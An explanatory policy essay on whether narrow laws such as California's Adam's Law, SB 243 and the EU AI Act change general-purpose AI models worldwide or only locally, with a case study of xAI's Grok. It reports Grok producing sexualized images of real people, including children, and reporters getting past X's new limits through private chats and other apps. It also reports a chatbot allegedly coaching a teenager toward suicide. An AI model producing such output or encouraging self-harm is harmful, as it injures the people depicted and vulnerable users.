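# Do Narrow AI Laws Change How General-Purpose Models Behave Everywhere?

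## What a narrow AI law is, and where a developer can change a model's behaviour

Most binding rules on artificial intelligence deal with one kind of harm in one territory. The products these rules cover often run on large models that serve users in many countries. When a local rule applies to such a model, the developer can change the model itself, which also affects users elsewhere, or change only what users in that territory see.

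One example is California's Senate Bill 1119, or Adam's Law, which the state's governor approved on 10 September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which converse in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. From 1 July 2027, under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets under-18s use such a chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging a child to self-harm. The law covers chatbots available to users in California, but the company may well use one model for the whole world, so that a teenager in Fresno and a pensioner in Lisbon are using the same model. It is not obvious whether the pensioner's chatbot will change because of the law, or whether it should.

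A narrow law, such as California's Adam's Law, is aimed at one harm, sector or type of use. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes rules for developers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different products. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, these developers must document how they trained and tested the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Adam's Law regulates what a model may tell a fifteen-year-old, which these duties do not, and even covers flattery "disproportionate to the context". Narrow laws cover less, but they often regulate what a product says in more detail. EU lawmakers also started with narrower rules. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, notes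 that earlier drafts of the Act dealt only with end uses, and that the final version added the developers of the underlying models.

### Where behaviour can change

Developers build a model in two broad stages. First they train a network on a very large body of data to produce a base model. Then, in post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep a certain manner. The result is a long list of numbers called weights. The shared model is the set of weights that serves users in every region and product. The service layer is everything around the weights that shapes what a user gets, from hidden instructions to age checks.

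Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. After screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system adds an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Filters are harder to classify, because a keyword list has no trained parameters but a trained classifier is itself a small model. Both count as part of the service layer here, because a developer can replace either one without changing the shared model.

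The table's orderings of cost and speed are rough and rest partly on *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. According to the survey, training and data curation need heavy computation, large datasets and access to the training pipeline, while prompts and filters do not.

| Where | Cost and speed of a change | Can it differ by user or country? |
|---|---|---|
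| Training data | Filtering is cheap, but it takes a new base model to have any effect; slowest | No, short of training a second base model |
| Post-training | Computation, new examples and fresh testing; faster than a new base model | Only if the model learns to react to context, or the developer keeps separate versions |
| Sampling of words | Almost free for a simple setting, dearer for methods that weigh several continuations; immediate | Yes, request by request |
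| System prompt | An edit to a text; works from the next conversation | Yes |
| Input and output filters | Building the classifier and running it on live traffic; quick to switch on | Yes |
| Age and location checks | Data collection, errors and appeals; moderate | Yes, that is their purpose |
| Interface | Ordinary software work; fast | Yes, account by account |
| Withdrawal | Lost users and revenue; immediate | Yes |

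To meet a duty not to encourage a minor to self-harm, for example, a developer could try to remove text that promotes self-harm from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help a weapon-maker, using a keyword list and then a small classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, but they had to train their models from scratch because filtering doesn't change a finished model. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as many as models with only post-training safeguards.

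Encouraging self-harm, however, is a propensity rather than a piece of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but works badly for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) offers related evidence. Adding text from the forum 4chan made base models more toxic, yet the same models came out less toxic after later correction, apparently because they had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A chatbot trained without any talk of self-harm might likewise miss the signs in a teenager's messages. Filtering could still remove detailed information about methods, but useful knowledge could be lost with it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as their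 test subject, and filtering set their largest models back in that subject by a factor of 7,000 in computation. If a developer did the same to protect teenagers in California, users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Manila, would also lose the model's medical knowledge.

Post-training suits a duty about manner much better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method. The developer trains the model on examples of good refusals, then lets it practise while two separate scoring models rate its replies, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Training pushes the model towards replies with a high combined score:

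$$R = \alpha R_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{safety}}$$

The weight on helpfulness, α, is typically between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, one point of helpfulness makes up for the loss of about 2.3 points of safety. To comply with the Californian duty, a developer could lower α, or retrain the safety scorer to give a very low score to any reply that goes along with a child's wish to self-harm. Both options change the shared model's weights for every user, including the pensioner in Lisbon.

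A developer can train the shared model to behave differently when the context indicates a teenager. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in the company's specification of how its models should act. A developer can also attach an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, to a frozen model, in principle only for some users. Sun and colleagues count adapters as part of the model, and each one would need its own testing. Post-training of any sort also tends to change a model less deeply than it appears to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports the argument that safety training often forms a "wrapper" over abilities that the model still has.

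Next comes sampling. At each step the model gives every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment) a score *z*, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. A low value makes the likeliest word nearly certain, and a high value spreads the chances. Turning the temperature down would not satisfy the duty, because it makes the model more consistent and no kinder: if the likeliest reply is harmful, the child gets it almost every time. Safety-aware methods instead use safety information in choosing the continuation. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested one, SafeBeam, and found that it benefited when safety measures had entered the training of the base model from the start. A change that looks shallow can therefore depend on a deep one. (Some watermarks,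 hidden signals that let a detector recognise generated text, also work at the sampling stage.)

A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes using the system prompt on Claude.ai, together with training, to guide how Claude handles suicide and self-harm. An operator in California could add a paragraph for accounts that seem to belong to minors. Prompts can also make behaviour worse. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app, in September 2025 over its sexually explicit output. The developers blamed the third-party model they had built on, but the court examined their changes to the system prompt and how they had set the safety constraints, and held them responsible.

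A developer complying through filters would use one classifier to detect signs of self-harm in a child's messages and bring up a crisis line, and another to block replies that encourage self-harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company runs several classifiers alongside a conversation and can add instructions to the system prompt when one is triggered. The main drawback for users is false alarms, as when an oversensitive filter interrupts a student's essay on suicide in *Hamlet*. Filters can also be used outside the service layer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, points out that developers can run similar classifiers offline to clean data for later training or to build new training examples from user logs. A filter made for one state could therefore shape the next version of the shared model.

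Age and location checks determine which prompt, filter or interface each user gets, without changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced software for ChatGPT's consumer plans that estimates whether an account likely belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* describes the feature as launched but still to come in the EU, so its availability has differed by region. Compliance with the duty in question then depends on the software's accuracy, because a fifteen-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult version.

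Adam's Law prescribes part of the interface. By default, a child is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, gets no push notifications, and starts each conversation without anything carried over from earlier ones. Only a parent can change these settings. These defaults reduce long exchanges, though they don't stop the model from producing a harmful sentence. Long exchanges seem to have worried the drafters, since for users of 16 and over the statute mentions controls against memory that could "reinforce, recall, or extend" earlier talk on risky topics.

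The company can also stop serving the people a law covers. Adam's Law lets an operator shut children out, provided it publishes how it checks ages, and Anthropic already requires users of Claude to be at least 18. A company can do the same to a whole country by geoblocking, which means switching a function off for users who appear to be there. Withdrawal is fast and complete for those users, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Sun and colleagues give the example of Italy, whose data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data in its training. OpenAI brought the service back with better disclosures and user rights, but did not publicly clarify whether it had removed the data from the model.

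### Depth and reach

Responses to a narrow law differ in depth and reach. A developer can make the change in the service layer, sampling, post-training or the base model, and can apply it to one jurisdiction, one group of users worldwide, or everyone. A change is local compliance if it applies only to users in the place that requires it, and a worldwide default if it applies to all users even though only some places require it. The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, is a claim about reach and doesn't specify how deep the change goes.

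How deeply a change alters the model doesn't determine how many users see its effect. A company could show a break reminder to every user worldwide without changing the model's weights. It could also retrain the shared model to treat teenagers differently, and if the training works as intended, the visible effect would be limited to teenagers.

Adam's Law lets an operator either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone it serves in the state. Under the second option, adult Californians would face a one-hour session limit until the operator actually knew they were adults. Few companies are likely to want that, so in practice the law encourages age checks, which happen in the service layer.

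Depth matters for safety because a shallow change protects only the people who use that product. If a business rents the same model to build its own app, that app does not automatically include the consumer app's prompt or age checks. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run, gets only what training put into the weights, and the developer cannot recall that copy.

### Whom the law binds

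Narrow laws usually bind whoever offers the service and rarely name the model. California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243 of October 2025, puts its duties on the "operator", which the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) defines as anyone who offers people in California a platform for talking to such chatbots. Adam's Law has almost the same definition. The operator is sometimes the model's developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but often it is a smaller firm that rents a model. Creativity Machine's *Regulating AI “Companion Chatbots”* (2026), a newsletter article on SB 243, stresses that such a firm cannot shift its liability to the company it rents from.

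The smaller firm therefore has to comply with only some of the means to do so. It can write prompts, add filters and cap sessions, but it usually cannot retrain the model. It can also use its contract to put pressure on the developer. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises businesses that deploy other companies' chatbots to revisit their vendor contracts, both to require compliance with SB 243 and to secure the ability to monitor and report conversations. If enough customers ask for the same assurance, the developer may find it simpler to change the shared model than to help each customer separately. A state law could plausibly change a model's behaviour worldwide in this way, but the developer could just as well offer an optional filter, or write a licence that forbids customers to serve minors, which would put the duty back on the customer.

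EU law regulates part of this exchange directly. Article 53 requires the model's developer to give downstream firms the information they need to comply themselves. But even a duty that names the model can lead a developer to act in the service layer. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Sun and colleagues note that the Act's code of practice lists input and output filters among the suitable measures.

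Their account of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, shows a similar split. An American settlement restricted access to Clearview's database of faceprints but not to its recognition algorithm, so the company could still sell the algorithm without the database.

### What would show that a law caused a change

A developer that does what a narrow law requires may have done it for other reasons. The most direct evidence that the law was the reason is a company statement that names it. Even that should be read with care, because a company can credit a law to look obedient, or present a legal duty as its own idea. Shared wording is weaker evidence. For example, SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, and Anthropic's published procedures for users at risk of suicide contain the same phrase. This hints at the law's influence, but the phrase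 is also common in medicine.

Timing gives a little evidence of whether a law caused a change. OpenAI announced its principles for teenagers on 18 December 2025, two weeks before SB 243 took effect. A change made just before a deadline is more suggestive than one made a year early, though a deadline can also determine the date of a change the company had already planned.

Comparing places gives stronger evidence. If a function changes where the rule applies but stays the same in neighbouring places, there are few explanations other than the rule. This test works best when a company complies only locally. Once the company changes its default worldwide, there is no unaffected place left to compare, and outsiders can't easily tell a law with global influence from a law with none. An unusual detail in the law can help in that case. California's SB 243 required a reminder to take a break at least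 every three hours for known minors. If that exact interval appeared in Portugal, it would be hard to explain without the California law.

Developers also have reasons other than statutes to change their products, and in child safety those reasons are strong. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes several lawsuits alleging that chatbots facilitated suicide as background to SB 243. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after what a California State Senate press release describes as coaching by ChatGPT. One death can lead to a lawsuit, hostile press, a statute and a product change, without the statute having caused the change. Where a company makes the change can help show the cause. A company that mainly fears lawsuits has reason to act wherever families might sue, while one that fears only the Californian statute has reason to find out which of its users are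 in California.

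## The case that a narrow local rule changes the model for everyone

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run its business in two ways. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford said that the EU need not force its standards on anyone because "market forces alone are sufficient". This is the de facto version of the effect; in the de jure version, other governments copy the rule.

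Bradford's theory extends an older idea, the California effect, from the American states to the world. Under the theory, any jurisdiction that meets five conditions could have the same power, though in 2021 Bradford thought only the EU met them all.

### Bradford's five conditions

The regulated market has to be too large to abandon. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more. Developers of general-purpose models have a strong reason to stay in a market that size, because they pay most of the cost before the first sale. Leaving the EU after training a model would save them little and lose them all their European revenue. A local rule is also more likely to spread because few companies make the leading models. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that large firms can act together,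 as Google and Facebook did when they applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide, so that none of them loses ground to the others.

The jurisdiction also needs the capacity to write workable rules and punish those who break them. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, but staffing is a weaker point. The European Commission expected each member state to hire 1 to 25 extra people under the draft Act. California relies less on its own officials. According to the California State Senate, Adam's Law lets harmed families sue over several kinds of violation and requires independent audits, whose findings go to the Attorney General.

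Third, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, the rule must be stricter than other jurisdictions' rules on at least one point, though not necessarily on every point. Strictness stops helping when two jurisdictions have incompatible requirements, because no single version of a product can satisfy both.

The fourth condition is that the people the rule protects can't easily move away. Bradford contrasts capital, which can relocate when regulation becomes a burden, with consumers, who mostly stay put. A family won't leave California to get a more permissive chatbot. A business that rents a model has more freedom because it may be able to shift some of its work abroad. Teenagers can also use a VPN to appear to be somewhere else. This makes the rule less effective at protecting them, but it also makes it riskier for the developer to rely on location checks.

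Bradford says that the last condition, that companies can't profitably split the product by market, does "the most analytical work" in the theory. It can hold for several reasons:

- **Law.** Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. The release of an open-weight model is similar, because anyone anywhere can download the same file.
- **Technology.** Bradford's example is privacy by design, where engineers build a product to one standard from the start. A model's weights are at least as hard to divide, since the same numbers produce every answer.
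- **Economics.** A company may be able to make two versions but lose the savings of scale.
- **Reputation.** Some firms can't afford to let customers think that their interests count for less than those of Europeans. In child safety this could be the strongest reason of all. A company that had a working safeguard against self-harm and switched it on only in California would have a hard time explaining this to a family in Ohio.

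The service layer, however, is easy to vary by region. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe through a software update to meet a 2018 revision of the rules and left cars elsewhere unchanged. The fifth condition therefore holds best for rules that a developer can satisfy only by changing the weights.

### The developer's choice as an inequality

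Siegmann and Anderljung express the choice as a comparison of profits. Suppose a developer has already decided to stay in the regulated market and comply there. Outside that market, it earns a yearly profit of $V_0$ from a version without the rule and $V_1$ from a version with it. A second version costs $D$ a year to maintain. The developer also risks treating some users inside the regulated market as outsiders, at an expected cost of $E$. Applying the rule everywhere pays if

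$$V_1 > V_0 - D - E$$

which rearranges to

$$V_0 - V_1 < D + E$$

The left side is the value lost by applying the rule where nobody requires it. The right side is the cost of a second version plus the expected cost of misplacing users. (Siegmann and Anderljung's fuller account also includes the cost of proving compliance separately for each version.)

An invented company, for example, might have revenue of 10 billion dollars a year, a fifth of it from the regulated market. The rule costs 0.5% of revenue wherever the company applies it. That comes to 10 million dollars a year in the regulated market, which the company has to pay in any case, and another 40 million if it applies the rule everywhere else. Maintaining a second version of the model instead would cost 15 million a year, but a serious failure to identify protected users would cost 500 million in fines and lawsuits.

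If the chance of such a failure is 2% a year, its expected cost is 10 million, which brings the total cost of keeping two versions to 25 million. That is less than the 40 million lost by applying the rule everywhere, so the company complies only locally. If the chance is 6%, the expected cost rises to 30 million and the total to 45 million, so it is cheaper to give everyone the restricted version. The two options cost the same at 5%, and above that the company saves money by applying the rule everywhere, even if the rule and the cost of applying it everywhere stay the same.

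Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of identifying users to be low, because they thought a simple check, such as whether a user's IP address was in the EU, would probably be enough. That seems reasonable for a rule that depends only on location. A child-safety rule also depends on age, which is harder to establish, and a mistake can lead to a death and a lawsuit.

The left side can also be negative. If customers elsewhere prefer the restricted version, perhaps because they take it as a sign of quality, the company gains by offering it to everyone and might have done so without the law. But the left side can also grow. In Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), Bradford says the "high-water mark" of Europe's regulatory leadership has passed. Companies used to apply the toughest standard everywhere for simplicity, but now doing so "might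 earn them punishment elsewhere", and some may run regional versions despite the expense. Bradford's main example is American hostility to European rules on speech. A safeguard against encouraging children to self-harm is less likely to provoke that hostility.

### Rules that reach the training data

The cost of making a second version of a model depends mostly on how early in development the two versions have to separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early separation "early forking". A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" requires almost no early forking, so a developer can show it only to Europeans at almost no cost. A rule about what a model may learn from requires the versions to separate early, which makes a second version expensive.

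Training mixes the influence of billions of documents into one set of weights. The finished model has no switch that turns off a particular document's influence for users in France and leaves it on for users in Canada. If a law keeps some material out of the training data, the developer can train a second base model for the rest of the world or give everyone the model trained without it. Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate of 4.6 million dollars for training GPT-3 in 2020 and noted that the computation behind leading models had been doubling about every six months, so a second base model at the frontier would now cost far more. This is the strongest technical argument for worldwide effects, because it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill or its fear of getting users' locations wrong.

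Laws against child sexual abuse material are the clearest case. Possessing such images is a crime in the United States and across the EU, so a developer can break the law by keeping them in a dataset, even before it trains a model. Checking where users live doesn't solve this, so the developer has to remove the material from the data, and every user gets a model trained on what remains.

The EU AI Act now requires developers to summarize their training data using the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to PYMNTS, a business news site, developers must explain in the summary how they filtered out unlawful data, including terrorist content and images of child sexual abuse. Because the summary covers the data behind the model, its description of those methods should hold for users in every country.

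The published answers are a poor basis for checking what developers removed. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by a research group in Dublin, had found 80 summaries, including those for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. The group gave a D+ for usefulness to every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it had evaluated, and a C to Gemini 3 Pro's. It could find no summary for another 46 models that it believed needed one. An article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, argues that the large developers are dodging the duty. The developers' own accounts have so far added little to the case for a worldwide effect, which therefore rests on the criminal law and on how training works.

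Abuse material is also a weak example because so many countries ban it that its removal can't show one jurisdiction changing a model for the others. Copyright would make a better test. The same template includes a question about how developers respect opt-outs from text and data mining, which EU law allows rights holders to make. If a developer drops a newspaper's archive because of an opt-out, users in Brazil get a model that wasn't trained on it, regardless of Brazilian law.

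Few narrow laws affect training data, however. Most regulate what a product does, and O'Brien and colleagues suspected from their experiments that filtering works better for removing precise knowledge than for changing how a model behaves. A developer could also train one filtered base model and then teach a copy the missing material for use elsewhere. That would be out of the question for abuse images but possible for lawful text, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected such later adjustments to cost much less than forking the model early in development.

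### A forecast from 2022

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted which parts of the proposed AI Act companies would choose to apply outside the EU. The proposal put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring.

| Part of the proposed Act | Forecast of worldwide adoption by companies | Main reason |
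|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Perhaps | Recommendation algorithms might need deep changes |
| Bans on social scoring and live biometric identification | Probably not | They mainly concern governments |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, but weak | Cheap to extend, and equally cheap to confine to the EU |
| High-risk: risk management and monitoring | Plausible | A company sets up the process once |
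| High-risk: documentation | Reasonably likely | Customers elsewhere may want it, and few will object |
| High-risk: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reasonably likely | The work may improve the underlying model |
| High-risk: quality of training data | Possible | Needs early forking, but a demand for local data would force separate versions |
| Medical devices, toys, machinery | Likely, if the duties are new | Medical device makers, for example, tend to sell one product worldwide |
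| Hiring and management of workers | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see compliance as quality |
| Credit scoring and most government uses | Probably not | Markets are regional |
| Foundation models | Likely for some | Depends on the law's scope, the market and the depth of the change |

Siegmann and Anderljung saw several ways in which EU duties could reach developers of what they called foundation models, roughly the final Act's general-purpose models. The Act might bind developers directly, or customers building high-risk products might demand compliance by contract. Developers might also want the reputation that comes with compliance, or want to sell high-risk products themselves. A worldwide effect would depend on how large the high-risk market became and whether compliance required changes to the training of the base model. If customers could comply by retraining the model slightly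 or filtering its output, its developer might not have to change anything. A developer could also refuse high-risk customers. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 already forbade using it to decide who gets credit, a job or housing.

Part of this forecast has since come true, because the final Act binds developers of general-purpose models directly. But many of their duties concern documents, and a company can publish a document worldwide without changing how its model behaves, so a fair test of the forecast has to look at behaviour separately. The row on telling people about AI is the easiest to check, because the Act's related duty to mark AI-generated content leaves a visible trace. Anthropic's worldwide watermark for Claude at first appears to go further than the weak effect in the forecast.

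### What companies say about the AI Act

The broadest recent evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analyzed more than 100,000 data points on 2,973 companies worldwide (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). The underlying project collects public disclosures and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Of the firms that cite the AI Act, 47% are headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation calls this a visible Brussels effect, though "not yet broad-based".

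The 47% is a share of only about 205 firms, because 13% of the companies have a formal AI governance framework and 53% of those mention the Act. About 96 of these firms, or 3% of the whole sample, are based outside the EU. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the companies surveyed is based outside the EU. If it is four-fifths, for instance, then non-EU firms cite the Act much less often than EU firms do.

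A firm based outside the EU may follow the Act because the law requires it to. An American bank that cites the Act, for example, may only be describing its duties in Frankfurt. Hajdari writes that foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats a law's own reach abroad as one kind of Brussels effect and voluntary adoption by companies as another.

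Even a voluntary commitment in a governance policy is weak evidence about a model. The study did not compare a chatbot's answers in Paris and Chicago, and a company can appoint a board committee, cite the Act and leave its model unchanged. Only 12.4% of the companies in the study require a person to review individual AI decisions, which shows the gap between policy and practice. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times that favours the Act, argues that separate governance systems for each market may prove too complex and legally risky, but concedes that "influence is not the same as impact". The finding in the Foundation's report that relates most closely to the models themselves is that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with elements of the EU's code of practice for AI to keep their access to the European market.

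### When other legislatures copy the rule

A local rule can also spread because other lawmakers adopt it. When Adam's Law passed in California, Senator Steve Padilla said it "stands to become the national blueprint" for children's safety online, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks expected it to become "a model for the country". This de jure spread could happen even if every chatbot company complied only in California at first.

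The EU's record with AI is a reason for caution about expecting other governments to copy a local rule. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* quotes the Council of the EU as saying, when it adopted the AI Act, that the Act "can set a global standard". *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found few imitators: Peru had passed laws that echo the Act, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. California's rules may be more likely to spread within the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how companies that already comply with a strict rule lobby for it elsewhere so that their competitors bear the same cost. They found this to be common for American and Californian rules but documented for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme.

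Each state that copies the rule also brings more of the developer's revenue under it, which reduces the cost of applying it everywhere else. Suppose other states copied the rule in the invented example until it covered three-fifths of the company's revenue. Applying it in the remaining markets would then cost 20 million a year instead of 40 million. Two versions would still cost 25 million at the lower risk of 2%, so the company would save money by giving everyone the same version, provided the laws were similar enough for one version to satisfy them all.

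## The case that developers comply only where they must

On the opposing view, a narrow law only adds a conditional rule to the software around the model. For example, an engineer can have the software add a prompt and a filter when an account appears to belong to a child in California, and leave the product unchanged for everyone else. Billing details and account types already help companies identify the users a law covers.

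Such a switch costs little, because the same software already varies by language, country and subscription. It is also easy to reverse if a court strikes the law down. And as narrow laws multiply, it becomes more expensive to apply all their restrictions worldwide. Suppose ten jurisdictions each pass a different rule, and each rule costs a company 0.5% of revenue wherever it is applied. Applying all ten everywhere costs 5% of worldwide revenue, while applying each only where it is law costs 0.5% of revenue in those ten jurisdictions and nothing elsewhere.

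### The experimentalism critique

Ben Crum of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that Bradford's theory overstates how far the AI Act will reach. Crum mainly questions whether AI meets the theory's condition that companies can't profitably split a product by market. Internet platforms are hard to split because they connect people across borders and other businesses rely on them as infrastructure. AI applications, in Crum's account, work more like plug-ins. Customers can easily swap one model for another, and much of the revenue depends on intermediaries, such as carmakers and software developers, that adapt the system to their own needs. A supplier that already tailors its product for each client can also tailor it for a country.

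Crum also doubts that a few giants will dominate AI as they dominate the internet, and cites the efficient Chinese model DeepSeek as a sign that scale matters less than it seemed to. A less concentrated market would weaken another basis for the theory.

Crum also argues that the Act gives other governments little to copy, because most of it lays down procedures and leaves the actual standards for later. Makers of high-risk systems largely certify their own products, standards bodies write the technical detail, and regulators impose fines only after a long exchange with the company. Crum makes an exception for the Act's outright bans, which other countries may well adopt. The alternative in the paper's title, experimentalist governance, is a theory in which jurisdictions facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow what works. Rules may still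 converge this way, with the EU learning from other jurisdictions as much as it teaches them.

Crum does not dispute the size of the EU's market or its capacity to regulate. The article, from August 2025, is a forecast and does not examine what companies did. Its point about splitting products holds for applications but is weaker for the underlying models, since a carmaker can offer a different assistant in every country while running them all on the same weights. The critique therefore applies more strongly to rules about what a product may do than to rules about training data.

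### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), is available on Musk's social network X and through its own app and website. Virginia alleges that Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press story on two later lawsuits. Users could give Grok a photograph of a real person, in some cases a child, and get back an image of that person in a bikini or lingerie, or in a provocative pose. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images that users made and spread on X at 23,000 or more.

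Part of the problem was in the service layer. Virginia alleges that Grok's published system prompts told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage.

Governments reacted quickly. The Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reported that by 15 January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and the Philippines was preparing to. The UK and the EU were looking into breaches of their online safety laws, France and India had issued warnings, Brazil had called for an investigation, and California had just opened one.

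X began by restricting image editing to paying users, but TechSpot (2026) reported that this stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, with a long press in X's app, or in the standalone Grok app.

On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, for all users, paying or not. It also announced a geoblock on generating images of real people in similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW, which included the UK, according to TechSpot. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked altered images worldwide but generated ones only where the law forbade them.

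### One company, two answers

Comparing two companies' responses to a law is difficult because companies differ in size, customers and politics. In the Grok case, the company, the scandal and the date were the same and the two functions were similar, yet one restriction applied to everyone and the other only in some countries. A general company policy of complying globally, or of complying only locally, can't explain that difference, so the decision seems to have depended on the function.

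X did not explain the difference, but there is a plausible reason for it. Editing starts from a photograph of an identifiable person, often a private individual, and it caused most of the outrage. Few customers would openly defend it, so X lost little goodwill by blocking it everywhere and probably gained some. Generating a picture of a celebrity in a swimsuit is lawful in many countries, and xAI had marketed Grok as less restrictive than its rivals, so a worldwide block on generation would have removed more of what it was selling.

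The geoblock also gives some evidence of how deeply the model was changed. If Grok makes an image for a user in one country and refuses the same request in another, the shared weights must still contain the ability to make it. X described the editing block only as "technological measures". Since the company announced that block within weeks of the outcry, a filter or a changed prompt seems more likely than new training.

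### Whether the blocks worked

Journalists soon found gaps in the new limits. On the morning after the announcement, the Associated Press confirmed that free users could still reach the editing tool through a button on X and through Grok's app and website. A free account based in California could also generate images of people in bikinis. A reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed the clothing from them on X, in its app and on its website, where he didn't need an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, which recounts that test, suggests that the limits may have covered only images of women.

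Reuters ran a larger test, described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts and warned it that the people shown did not consent. The reporters, in the US and the UK, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues (Gairola, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, 2026). In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82% (Android Headlines, *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*).

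Because the reporters uploaded photographs, they were mostly testing editing, which X had said it was blocking for everyone. The result is therefore no evidence that worldwide blocks work better than geoblocks. The total also combines British and American attempts, so it can't show whether being in a geoblocked country made any difference.

The clearest improvement was in Grok's public account on X, which no longer produced "the same flood of sexualized imagery", according to the Irish Examiner's version of the Reuters story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Gairola writes that reporters got the images by prompting Grok privately. X's announcement about editing referred to "the Grok account", which answers in public, so the block may never have covered private chats. Whether a user could get such an image seems to have depended at least as much on whether they asked publicly or privately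 as on their country. Problems also lasted well beyond January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform.

### Where the investigations stand

Nearly eleven months later, the British and European investigations are still open, and California appears to have announced no outcome.

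Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported that the Act limits Ofcom's power to investigate images that people make with standalone chatbots. The case is therefore about whether X dealt with the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network. Several of the gaps that journalists found were in the standalone app and website, where the duty to deal with that risk is weakest. This fits the view that companies do little more than the law requires, though X's own chat interface also had gaps.

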